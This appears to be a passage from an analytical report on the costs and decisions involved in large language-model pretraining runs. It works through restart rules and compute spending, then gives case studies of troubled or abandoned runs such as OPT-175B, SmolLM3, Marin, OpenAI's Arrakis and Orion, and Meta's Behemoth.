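For a job of 41.2 months, the best choice is to wait a year. The new computer is then 1.59 times as fast and needs 26 months, so the job finishes after 38 months, more than three months sooner than if it had started immediately. For any job shorter than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, waiting delays the result. This threshold is again 1/g, although Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish, while Sevilla and colleagues fixed the finish date and looked for the most work. *Simulations* (2012), a physics paper, repeats the calculation under the heading "When not to compute" and cautions that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

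The same reasoning can tell a team whether progress elsewhere has made its own half-finished run obsolete. After a time t, a new run with the latest chips and algorithms would be e^(gt) times as fast as the old one, so k in the restart rule is e^(gt). For a run with a planned length of L, restarting saves time only if

t/L < 1 − e^(−gt)

The right-hand side is always smaller than gt, so the condition can hold only if L is longer than 1/g. Steady progress in hardware and algorithms therefore never justifies restarting a run with a planned length below 1/g, however far along the run is. At recent rates of progress, 1/g is about eight months. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days, well under that.

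Chips don't always improve steadily, though. Epoch AI notes that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A team that could suddenly train twice as fast would save time by restarting at any point in the first half of its run. But it would need to have the new chips already, and delivery often takes a long time.

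### What frontier runs cost

Few companies publish the cost of a run, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million and used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Pretraining MAI-Base-2, another large model, took about 15 million GPU-hours, which would cost $30–45 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

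Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data, puts the most expensive known run as of July 2026 at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's, after adjusting for inflation. That is roughly a doubling every year, well below the long-run growth rate of 3.5 times a year in the table's last row. At the slower rate, the best length in that row would be 5.5 months instead of 4.4. Growth may have slowed partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI described this as a break in the trend and expected growth to resume, because the supply of compute had kept growing.

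Final training runs are a small part of what companies spend on developing models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies, using press reports for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
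| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The other 77% to 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. That share would include the cost of an abandoned run, which outsiders can't separate from the cost of ordinary experiments.

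These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, it drops to about 12%. For OpenAI, Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company had spread its research costs over, and to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5 (code-named Orion) from the likely cluster size and run length.

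Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing suggests a similar emphasis on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the estimated cost of training Grok 4 in less than five days.

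A company of that size can bear losing even a few hundred million dollars on a bad run. It may care more about the months the run takes and the other work its largest cluster can't do during that time. A startup that has raised only enough money for a single run may never get to use what it learned.

### Costs that are easy to miss

Stopping a run often saves no cash, at least at first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes contracts that last from one to 20 years. A company with such contracts pays for much of its capacity regardless of what it runs. If the alternative in the worked example would use the same $40 million of machine time as finishing the run, and the company has to pay for that time anyway, it can leave the cost out of both options. It then compares $45 million for finishing with $60 million for the alternative. Stopping is still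 better by $15 million, but only if the team has the alternative ready to start.

If no other job is ready when a run stops, the machines sit idle. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $34 million a week, so about three idle days would cancel the whole advantage of stopping. Replacing one large run with many small experiments also wastes some capacity. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A team that suspects it will have to stop should therefore prepare the next job while the current one is still running.

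Delay also lowers the value of the finished model. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a model released three months late faces competitors about 3.5 points stronger. If this cut the model's value by 5% each month, a model worth $150 million on time would be worth about $129 million after three months, and a restart that looked sensible on training costs alone might no longer pay.

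Staff time is harder to price. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. A troubled run also takes up the time of the people who would otherwise be designing its replacement. They may spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there, and a budget that counts only GPU-hours leaves out that time.

Epoch AI suggests that companies with the largest runs may keep to proven methods because a failure costs them so much more, while companies with less compute have a stronger incentive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. Being able to stop early makes risky ideas cheaper to try. In the worked example, stopping a bad run after the early reading limits the loss to $5 million of further training instead of $40 million.

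Teams rarely learn that a run they stopped would have succeeded, though they do learn when a run they finished has failed. Suppose a team always stops runs that it gives a 0.3 chance of success, but half of them would have succeeded. In the worked example, continuing would then be worth $35 million instead of $5 million, well above the $20 million alternative. The team would keep making the wrong choice, and it could not find the mistake in its records because none of the stopped runs would have a final result.

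A team can check its judgment by finishing a few of the small runs it would normally stop. Before shutting down a large run, it can at least resume training from the last good checkpoint and lower the learning rate. This takes far less compute than finishing the run, and it produces a model the company might be able to use and a proper final loss to compare with the forecast. It can't show what the model would have learned from the rest of the data.

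## Public records of troubled runs: OPT-175B, SmolLM3 and Marin

Companies rarely publish what went wrong during a training run, so outsiders learn most about how teams handle problems from a few open projects. Meta released the engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 language model. Hugging Face explained in its training guide why it restarted SmolLM3, and the Marin project shared charts of its 32-billion-parameter model while the run was still going. All three runs had serious faults but still ended in a released model.

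### OPT-175B

Meta AI built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, and to give outside researchers a model of that size to study. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company released the 114-page logbook so that other researchers could build on the work and see how much human labour it took.

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarizes a talk by Susan Zhang of Meta about the OPT-175B run. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left them about two months for design and tuning.

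The OPT-175B team spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from other work at their lab, then tried a lower weight decay, some of GPT-3's published settings and a different limit on the size of gradients, often going back to earlier settings. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, the team later found a bug in its code for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. The team couldn't use results from before the fix to judge whether a setting was good or bad.

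Small runs were more useful for choosing data. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the team left those parts out of the large run.

The first full-size attempt, run 11, combined the team's best guesses. The engineers soon saw major problems in live readings of the loss and other measures, so they ended the run and began a new series, numbered 12, which produced the released model. Over these runs they tightened the limit on gradients, replaced the activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) and had the model learn how to represent word positions instead of using a fixed formula. They had no formal procedure for such choices and made most of them through debate within the team.

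Machines failed so often that Zhang and colleagues replaced over 100 of them in two months. They count at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, dates the training from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, which is 63 days. Susan Zhang gave the length as 56 days, and Run 11 may account for the difference. The calculation itself needed about 33 days, so the job was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time. Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook. If that covers the whole cluster, 33 days would have cost $2.0 million and 56 days $3.4 million.

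The more worrying interruptions were divergences, in which the loss rose and did not come back down. The engineers learned to look for two other signs around the time of a divergence. The first was a crash toward zero in the loss-scaling factor. OPT-175B stored its weights in a 16-bit format with a narrow range, so the software multiplied the loss by this factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and cut the factor whenever the gradients became too large for the format. A crash therefore meant that the gradients kept overflowing. The second sign was a spike in the size of the final layer's activations, which are its outputs.

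The engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. The last checkpoint before the loss rose could already contain the problem, so they looked for one where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. They could check the second condition only by training from that checkpoint for a while.

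The learning-rate cuts clearly affected held-out perplexity, but they would have had similar effects in a healthy run. The run then continued without diverging again, which was a better sign of repair.

The team also tried a simpler optimizer (the method that turns gradients into changes to the weights), but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software slowed the growth of the activations and ran faster.

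Teague records that the team had overlooked bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers a much wider range of values. Bfloat16 might have prevented some of the trouble, but it does not guarantee stability. Foreman describes an 80-billion-parameter attempt at Argonne in which three optimizers failed within the first 14 steps. He blames the use of bfloat16 in a model that wide, because tuning was unlikely to explain all three failures.

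Starting over became less practical as the deadline approached, and rolling back was probably the only way to finish. At the pace the team achieved, a new run would have taken about eight weeks of a three-month allocation.

The finished OPT-175B model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks with no examples in the prompt. With one or a few examples, its average was lower than GPT-3's. This was a good result for a run with so many interruptions, so frequent rollbacks are a poor reason to give up on a model.

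### SmolLM3

Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 H100 GPUs for nearly a month. Throughput collapsed within hours of the first launch. The shared storage couldn't keep the whole 24-terabyte dataset ready for use, so the team copied the data onto each machine's own disks, but sharp drops in throughput continued. The engineers suspected the hardware until they found they could reproduce the drops on any single machine.

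The remaining difference from the team's test runs was the planned number of steps. The dataloader, which feeds text to the model, built an index that grew with that number. The team replaced the dataloader with SmolLM2's, and throughput recovered, but the loss became noisier. The replacement read long files in order, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the data beforehand took about an hour and solved the problem.

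After the relaunch, training went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the model's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2 at the same stage. The new model was doing worse, even though it had better data, a similar training recipe and more parameters than SmolLM2's 1.7 billion.

The loss curve had not revealed the fault. The fault raised the loss, but the loss was still falling, and the team had no curve from a healthy version of the same model to compare it with. SmolLM2's loss per token wasn't comparable because SmolLM3 had a new tokenizer and data mix. Benchmark scores were also still rising, but too slowly.

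Hugging Face had already tested the changes in architecture and data. Tensor parallelism stood out among the few untested differences. SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU, but each copy of SmolLM3 had to be split across two. The team's earlier 3-billion-parameter experiments had produced sensible results, but they all used tensor parallelism, so comparing them with one another couldn't reveal a fault in it.

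To check, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design and data, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The engineers compared the weights and found that both GPUs had used the same random seed to set their starting values. The two parts of each split layer therefore began with matching random numbers instead of independent ones, so the model could still learn, but less efficiently.

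The fix gave each GPU a different seed, after which the two small versions matched in both loss and benchmark scores. The team also trained new 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new designs. Both beat the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and the new design did better than the old one. The team fixed the bug one day after noticing the gap.

The fault was present from the first step, so every checkpoint had it. The team could continue and probably get a model about as good as SmolLM2 for nearly twice the training cost, or it could start again. It chose to restart, discarding the training done on about 9% of the planned tokens. At the expected throughput of roughly 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second on each GPU, that was about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 to $60,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. By the restart rule, a corrected model had to learn only 1.1 times as fast as the faulty one for restarting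 to save time.

The rest of the run was mostly uneventful. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the finished model beat Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B and was competitive with 4-billion-parameter models.

Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints, the team might not have noticed the problem until it could compare finished models. Hugging Face advises teams without such checkpoints to ask the developers of a similar open model for theirs.

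### Marin

Marin starts a run without a fixed recipe, measures it closely and changes it as evidence comes in. Late in the training of its 8-billion-parameter model, the loss began to rise after the learning rate had become very low. According to *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the project's notes on that phase, the gradient in the output layer had exploded well before the loss moved. The team tried z-loss, a small penalty on large outputs, in a short side run. It seemed to prevent the rise, so they trained a new version of the phase with it, and it worked. They used z-loss in the next model from the start.

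That model had 32 billion parameters and followed most of the same recipe, but it had many more loss spikes than the 8-billion-parameter model. When the team posted the loss curve publicly, some readers said the run was doomed and others thought it looked acceptable. The team decided to tolerate spikes as long as the loss quickly returned to its earlier path. It also added measurements and tried a series of fixes.

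| Training step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Limit the gradient norm to 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Shrink updates more than two standard deviations above the recent average | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skip unusually large updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuild the optimizer's records using history from the last good checkpoint | A few thousand stable steps, then more spikes |
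| 80,000 | Switch to another optimizer, Muon | Spikes came slightly later, then the loss began to climb |
| 80,000 | Add QK-Norm to the attention layers | Spikes disappeared |

The team chose the early fixes by tracing what happened just before each spike. Gradient norms were usually around 0.2, and a much larger one often preceded a spike. Updates, the changes the optimizer makes to the weights, became unusually large even earlier. Limiting the updates at best made the spikes smaller, because something else caused them.

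By step 80,000, the model had spikes that none of these limits could prevent. The team concluded that the attention layers were the cause. These layers decide which tokens matter by comparing a list of numbers for each token, called a query, with similar lists for other tokens, called keys. If the queries and keys grow too large, the comparison scores become extreme and training can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales both before the comparison.

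One gap in the evidence for this diagnosis is that the team had accidentally switched off the limit on updates between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have contributed to the worst spikes. But the spikes still returned after the team rebuilt the optimizer records, which gave the limit valid statistics again. Adding QK-Norm stopped them permanently. The Marin team does not conclude that every large model needs QK-Norm, because Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, and different settings might also have worked.

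The team considered using QK-Norm from the beginning but decided against it, after an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both trained stably without it. Marin now attributes that decision partly to "hubris".

The team still had to choose whether to add QK-Norm to the existing model or start a new one. They kept the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm to the attention layers and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. This preserved what the other layers had learned while the attention layers adjusted. The loss jumped at first but recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps. Starting over would have discarded 2.68 trillion tokens of training, 42% of the final model's total. To catch up, a new run would have needed to learn about 1.7 times as fast, and nothing in Marin's account suggests that QK-Norm would have made it that much faster.

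The model trained for another 80,000 steps without spikes. The team then lowered the learning rate over a final 32,000 steps while training on a data mix with more mathematics and other selected text. This phase, called Bison, exposed two more faults.

One problem showed up in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. With the test's standard prompt, which marks calculations with special tags, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. It did much better when the same questions were formatted differently. The team found that GSM8K test questions had leaked into the training data in that other format. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these lowered the score on the standard prompt because the model had learned to expect the other format.

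The other fault appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there while the held-out loss didn't change. A damaged model would probably have done worse on both, so the team suspected the order of the data. To shuffle N pieces of text without storing a list of their new positions, the software used the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where x is the place in the training order, p(x) is the piece of text to read, and a and b are fixed numbers. If a and N share no common factor, every piece comes up exactly once. But if a is small, the order is hardly random. With a = 3, b = 0 and a million pieces, training starts with pieces 0, 3, 6 and 9, which may all come from the same source.

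The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole phase with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. This second version, Mantis, raised the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1 and the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2. That put the model ahead of OLMo 2 32B, which averaged 63.2 and had been the best base model with open data and code.

The discarded Bison phase used 1.07 trillion tokens, slightly more than the abandoned start of SmolLM3. Marin's model was over ten times as large, so the repeat took about 11 times as much compute. No other repeat in these records used more compute, even though the team kept five-sixths of the final run's steps. But the team mostly worked on other projects while keeping the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

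### When the plan is the problem

SmolLM3's poor results at 1 trillion tokens could easily have been blamed on its design. Hugging Face had changed the attention layers, the tokenizer and the data since SmolLM2, and any of these changes might have made the model worse. The comparison of small test models with and without tensor parallelism was decisive because the models differed only in that feature. If they had performed the same, the team would have had to reconsider the plan.

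Such tests are harder to run when a problem appears only in the large model. Marin had to try its fixes on the 32-billion-parameter run itself, and five failed before one worked. A rule to stop after three failed fixes would have ended a run that went on to produce a competitive model. The better reason to continue was that, for about 70,000 steps, the loss had returned to its previous trend after each spike. The model was still learning, and the problem was in one part of it.

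More stable training would have saved Meta weeks, but it would not have given OPT-175B more tokens or better data. The model followed GPT-3's design closely and was scheduled to train on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter, compared with 625 per active parameter for MAI-Base-2. Zhang and colleagues also found that Google's PaLM generally outperformed other models, even after allowing for its size, and suspected that the main reason was better and more varied training data.

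Marin's final model is a clearer example because the team had fixed the known faults. It scored 15.3 on MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano scored 68.3 with only 12 billion parameters. The Marin team thinks NVIDIA's training data probably explains the difference. A team can sometimes improve the plan without starting a new run. For example, the score on the HumanEval programming test rose from 29.3 to 42.7 between Bison and Mantis, probably in part because the team added Python code partway through the phase. But the same change of data and shuffle raised the MATH score by only five points, far too little to close the gap.

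These records also make repair look more reliable than it is, because a team that abandons a run after months of repairs has less reason to publish its notes.

Liang reported that Marin's 129-billion-parameter run beat its loss forecast. If a model does that but still performs badly on the tasks its developers care about, they have little reason to search the training code for a bug that raises the loss. They should first check the data, the later training and whether the target loss was low enough.

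## Runs that companies gave up or downgraded: Arrakis, Orion and Behemoth

Large AI companies don't publish logbooks of disappointing runs, so most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's Arrakis and Orion and Meta's Behemoth comes from reporters citing anonymous sources. These sources may know only part of a project, and outsiders can't check what they say. Orion is the best documented of the three because OpenAI later discussed the run in public and published the model's loss.

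### Arrakis

The Information, citing people with knowledge of the situation, reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had dropped a model called Arrakis. OpenAI began work on it in late 2022, after finishing GPT-4, which was meant to improve ChatGPT. Arrakis was meant to make the chatbot cheaper to run. A quick success would also have helped OpenAI show Microsoft how fast it could produce new models while the two companies were finishing a $10 billion deal. By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had canceled the launch because Arrakis didn't run as efficiently as expected.

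The savings were supposed to come from sparsity, which means using only some of the model's weights for each token. *OpenAI Is Human After All; ‘Sharing Is Caring,’ Researchers Tell Model Developers* (2023), a newsletter item by a colleague of the reporters, adds that the sparse model worked in early tests but did poorly afterwards, and says the reason is unclear. The item is available on an anonymous blog, so it is weak evidence, and "poorly" could refer to the model's answers or its speed. Sparsity itself was a reasonable bet, since Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 uses only about 3% of its weights per token.

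If the main report is right, Arrakis may have learned well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot costs $400 million a year to run. Two possible replacements could have the same loss and test scores but save different amounts. One that halves the cost saves $200 million a year, while one that cuts it by 10% saves $40 million, which may not cover the work of finishing, testing and switching to the new model.

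A team can measure much of what a model will cost to run before training it, because a model with random weights takes about as long to produce a token as a trained one. This is less true of sparse models, because training may lead them to send most tokens to the same few parts, leaving the other chips waiting for the ones that hold those parts. Nobody has reported whether this happened to Arrakis.

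The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Arrakis was also a test of a design for Orion, and that training went so slowly that a full-size run would have taken too long and cost too much. If so, the test was useful, because it exposed the problem before OpenAI had paid for the larger run.

OpenAI soon found another way to save money. *OpenAI reportedly canceled Arrakis, its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, published by The Decoder, relays a report that researchers turned to a faster version of GPT-4. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo at a third of GPT-4's input price and half its output price. The two models' losses were within 0.004 of each other, according to OpenAI's later figures. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project*, repeats The Information's report that the cancellation disappointed some Microsoft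 executives.

### Orion

OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, two former employees told Kahn (2025) for *The $19.6 billion pivot*. Kahn also cites the Wall Street Journal's report of at least two large training runs, each lasting several months, whose results fell short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI hasn't published what Orion cost, but there are general estimates for large runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that runs for models of GPT-5's size or larger could cost up to $1 billion in computing time, and the Journal estimated about half a billion dollars for a six-month run.

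A quarter of the way through training, Orion performed about as well as GPT-4, according to unnamed staff cited in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. (Other reports put this point at 20%.) If Orion was to use ten times GPT-4's compute, it had by then used two and a half times as much as GPT-4 did in total. Matching GPT-4 at that point was respectable, since the learning rate was probably still high, but it was no sign of a breakthrough. The rest of the run would multiply the compute by four, which would cut the reducible loss by about 22%, using the exponent from Microsoft's scaling law.

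By late summer 2024 the signs were worse. NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a syndicated Bloomberg story from that November, reports that Orion finished an initial round of training in September and fell short of the performance OpenAI wanted. Two unnamed people said that it struggled with coding questions it hadn't trained on, partly because it had too little coding data. They also said that OpenAI saw Orion as a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. After months of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a product, Orion still didn't meet the standard for release.

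The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* summarizes a separate report by The Information from the same month. The Information's sources said Orion was better with language but not consistently better at programming, and might cost more to run. The two reports agree closely, but the same few employees may have spoken to both outlets.

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI began a large run in May 2024, after several months of small ones, and then discovered that the training data was less diverse than researchers had thought. The small runs hadn't revealed this. OpenAI judged that it had spent too much time and money to start over, so researchers looked for more varied data and added it while training continued.

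Money already spent is a bad reason to continue, but continuing may still have been right. A model trained on data with too little variety keeps what it has learned and can learn more from better text, whereas a faulty random seed ruins the weights. A restart would therefore have thrown away useful training to fix a problem the team could partly fix during the run.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* gave another explanation in 2025, citing The Information's finding that some changes to pretraining worked on smaller models but not on larger ones. The newsletter described a similar problem with Arrakis, which had also done well in early tests. A scaling ladder is meant to catch this, but it works only if the team tests each change at several sizes and checks that the benefit holds as the models grow.

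OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) gives its price as 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got it first because OpenAI didn't have enough computing capacity to offer it to everyone at once. Less than two months later, when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API that July because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many tasks at a much lower price.

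### The team's own account

In April 2025, Altman and three people who had worked on GPT-4.5 discussed the run in a video. They had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and thought they had succeeded, as measured by effective compute (roughly, how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result).

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team judged progress mainly by loss on the company's held-out internal code. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they thought even a small fall in loss could bring a wide range of improvements, including some in judgment and nuance that standard tests miss. They had also seen that training a model to reason better in one domain didn't reliably help in others. On this view, developers should be more patient with a pretraining run than its scores on mathematics and coding tests would suggest.

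The team started the run with known problems unsolved and worked on them as it went. One group of faults took a long time to explain. Jobs occasionally failed with illegal memory accesses, perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of steps, and several other symptoms seemed to have separate causes. The engineers voted on the most likely explanation, and the one with the fewest votes turned out to be right. It was a bug in torch.sum, a routine that adds up numbers in the widely used PyTorch software. OpenAI's own code handled most of the calculation and used PyTorch's version only in unusual cases, which some of the training data happened to produce.

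Fixing the bug removed all the symptoms, and the team didn't need to restart the run. The bug had been there since early in training, but the team found it only about 40% of the way through. Faults this rare are easy to blame on bad hardware, particularly when a run needs several clusters of machines. Weights & Biases' summary gives no sign that the bug caused the disappointing test results. It does describe silent errors that took a lot of debugging to isolate, so the run's problems can't all have been visible in the loss.

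The GPT-4.5 run also left OpenAI with systems that would have let it retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. The team concluded that data now limited its best models more than compute did, and it expected progress to come from many small improvements in learning more from the same text. These lessons are hard for an outsider to price, but they belong in any estimate of what the run was worth.

### Did the Orion run fail?

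Pretraining continued to produce gains after GPT-4.5, although many people took that model's release as evidence that it had stopped doing so. Kahn wrote that the method's gains had levelled off, and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought OpenAI had run into fundamental limits. OpenAI's loss record, which Pachocki published in November 2026, shows that log-perplexity fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka cites the record as support for his view that pretraining never plateaued.

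The record also makes GPT-4.5 look much better than it did at the time. Its loss on OpenAI's code was 0.037 below GPT-4's and 0.028 above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later. OpenAI didn't release a model with a lower loss until February 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were more successful products, but they started from base models with higher losses.

OpenAI and its critics may have judged a good base model by the wrong measure when they compared GPT-4.5 with reasoning models on mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5 had not gone through the heavy RL that made those models good at such tasks. On AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored 137, 10 points above GPT-4o, which also had no reasoning training. A reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored about 152, slightly above o3, if it had gained the 15.5 points that separate o1 from GPT-4o.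 Nobody can check this guess, because no other model on OpenAI's chart uses GPT-4.5's base.

The loss was measured on code, yet programming was one of Orion's reported weaknesses. These facts are compatible because a model can get better at predicting the next token in a colleague's program, where much of the solution is already written, without getting much better at writing a correct program from a description.

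The loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The employees who called GPT-4.5 a smaller step were therefore right even by the pretraining team's preferred measure.

The 0.037 fall in loss also looks small for a tenfold increase in effective compute. With Microsoft's exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a third. If 0.037 were a third of GPT-4's reducible loss, that loss would be 0.11 and the loss floor would be about 0.80, but OpenAI's later models have gone well below 0.80. So either loss on OpenAI's code responds less to compute than Microsoft's loss does, or GPT-4.5 gained less than its team thought, or the chart understates the gain. The last is quite possible, because the tokenizer changed after GPT-4.

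The price was a bigger problem. A customer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 paid 15 to 30 times as much for those 10 points. At OpenAI's list prices, o1 cost only six times as much per token as GPT-4o and scored higher than GPT-4.5, although it used many extra tokens to think before answering. Some customers might still have preferred GPT-4.5 for writing and conversation, where reasoning models had less of an advantage, but few such uses could justify the price.

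Running cost also affects further training. In RL, a model writes many attempts at each problem, so a model that costs 15 times as much to run makes a fifteenth as many attempts for the same money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that considerations like this decided what OpenAI did next. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model, because doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long or used too much compute for experiments.

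I think the run worked, because pretraining produced a clearly better base model, but the product didn't pay for itself. A team that had stopped at the first weak coding results would have missed that improvement. But OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve the abilities its customers were paying for, and was probably right to use it.

### Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training, together with two smaller Llama 4 models. Behemoth was a mixture of experts with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token. Meta said the model already beat GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science benchmarks.

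Meta disclosed enough to allow a rough estimate of the cost. With 288 billion active parameters and a data mix of about 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule gives

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

or about twice the compute of MAI-Base-2. Meta reported using 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each. At that speed the calculation takes 48 days and about 37 million GPU-hours, worth $74 million to $111 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Interruptions, experiments and post-training would come on top.

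In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release from April to June, and then to the fall or later. According to the report, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier models to justify a release.

That July, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, described several possible causes in an account Meta hasn't confirmed. One was chunked attention, which saves computation by dividing text into blocks and limiting each token's attention to earlier text in its own block. A token at the start of a block therefore has almost no earlier text available to it. Other layers can carry some information between blocks, but the model may still fail to connect the steps of a long chain of reasoning that spans several blocks.

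Meta also changed how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts, the separate parts of a mixture-of-experts model. At first each expert picked the tokens it would process, which keeps all the experts equally busy during training. This is awkward when the finished model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the experts have no batch to pick from. Partway through the run, Meta switched to letting each token pick its experts. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta also changed its source of web data during the run, from public collections to pages it had gathered itself, and had trouble cleaning and deduplicating them.

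If this is accurate, Meta would have found Behemoth hard to diagnose. The changes to data and routing could each shift the training loss even when nothing was wrong, and a scaling ladder that left them out would have predicted the loss poorly. Chunked attention could mainly hurt performance on long reasoning problems, which contribute little to the average loss on ordinary text.

In 2026 there were also reports of Chinese developers restarting pretraining because of bad data. It is hard to judge whether restarting was wise without a developer's own account of how much training it discarded and how it traced the trouble to the data. Orion's team had a different problem with its data, and it kept the weights and changed the training text.

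The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Meta had finished pretraining Behemoth by July 2025 but held it back because of poor results in internal tests. Leaders of Meta's newly formed superintelligence lab were discussing whether to abandon it for a new model, and the teams working on it had stopped running tests. By late August, anonymous sources had told reporters that Meta was dropping the public release to concentrate on newer models.

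Meta did get some use from Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, one of the smaller Llama 4 models, which learned partly by imitating Behemoth's predictions. No loss figure or complete set of test results for Behemoth is public, so it can't be reassessed the way GPT-4.5 can from OpenAI's record. Meta, too, may have had a better base model than its tests suggested, though the reported design faults make that less likely than in OpenAI's case.

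### Why the companies changed course

None of the reports describes a model that had stopped learning, and the question in each case was whether the improvement was worth the cost. Anthropic seems to have faced the same question with Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024. One of NDTV's unnamed sources said that the finished model did better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and the cost of building and running it. Anthropic's chief executive said at the time that the company still planned to release the model, but it never did.

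SemiAnalysis, by contrast, reported that 3.5 Opus performed well. It said Anthropic used the model internally to write training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was far cheaper to offer to customers. Both accounts could be true. A large model may be worth finishing to help train smaller ones even when few customers would pay to use it, and a team that counts only expected sales will undervalue it.

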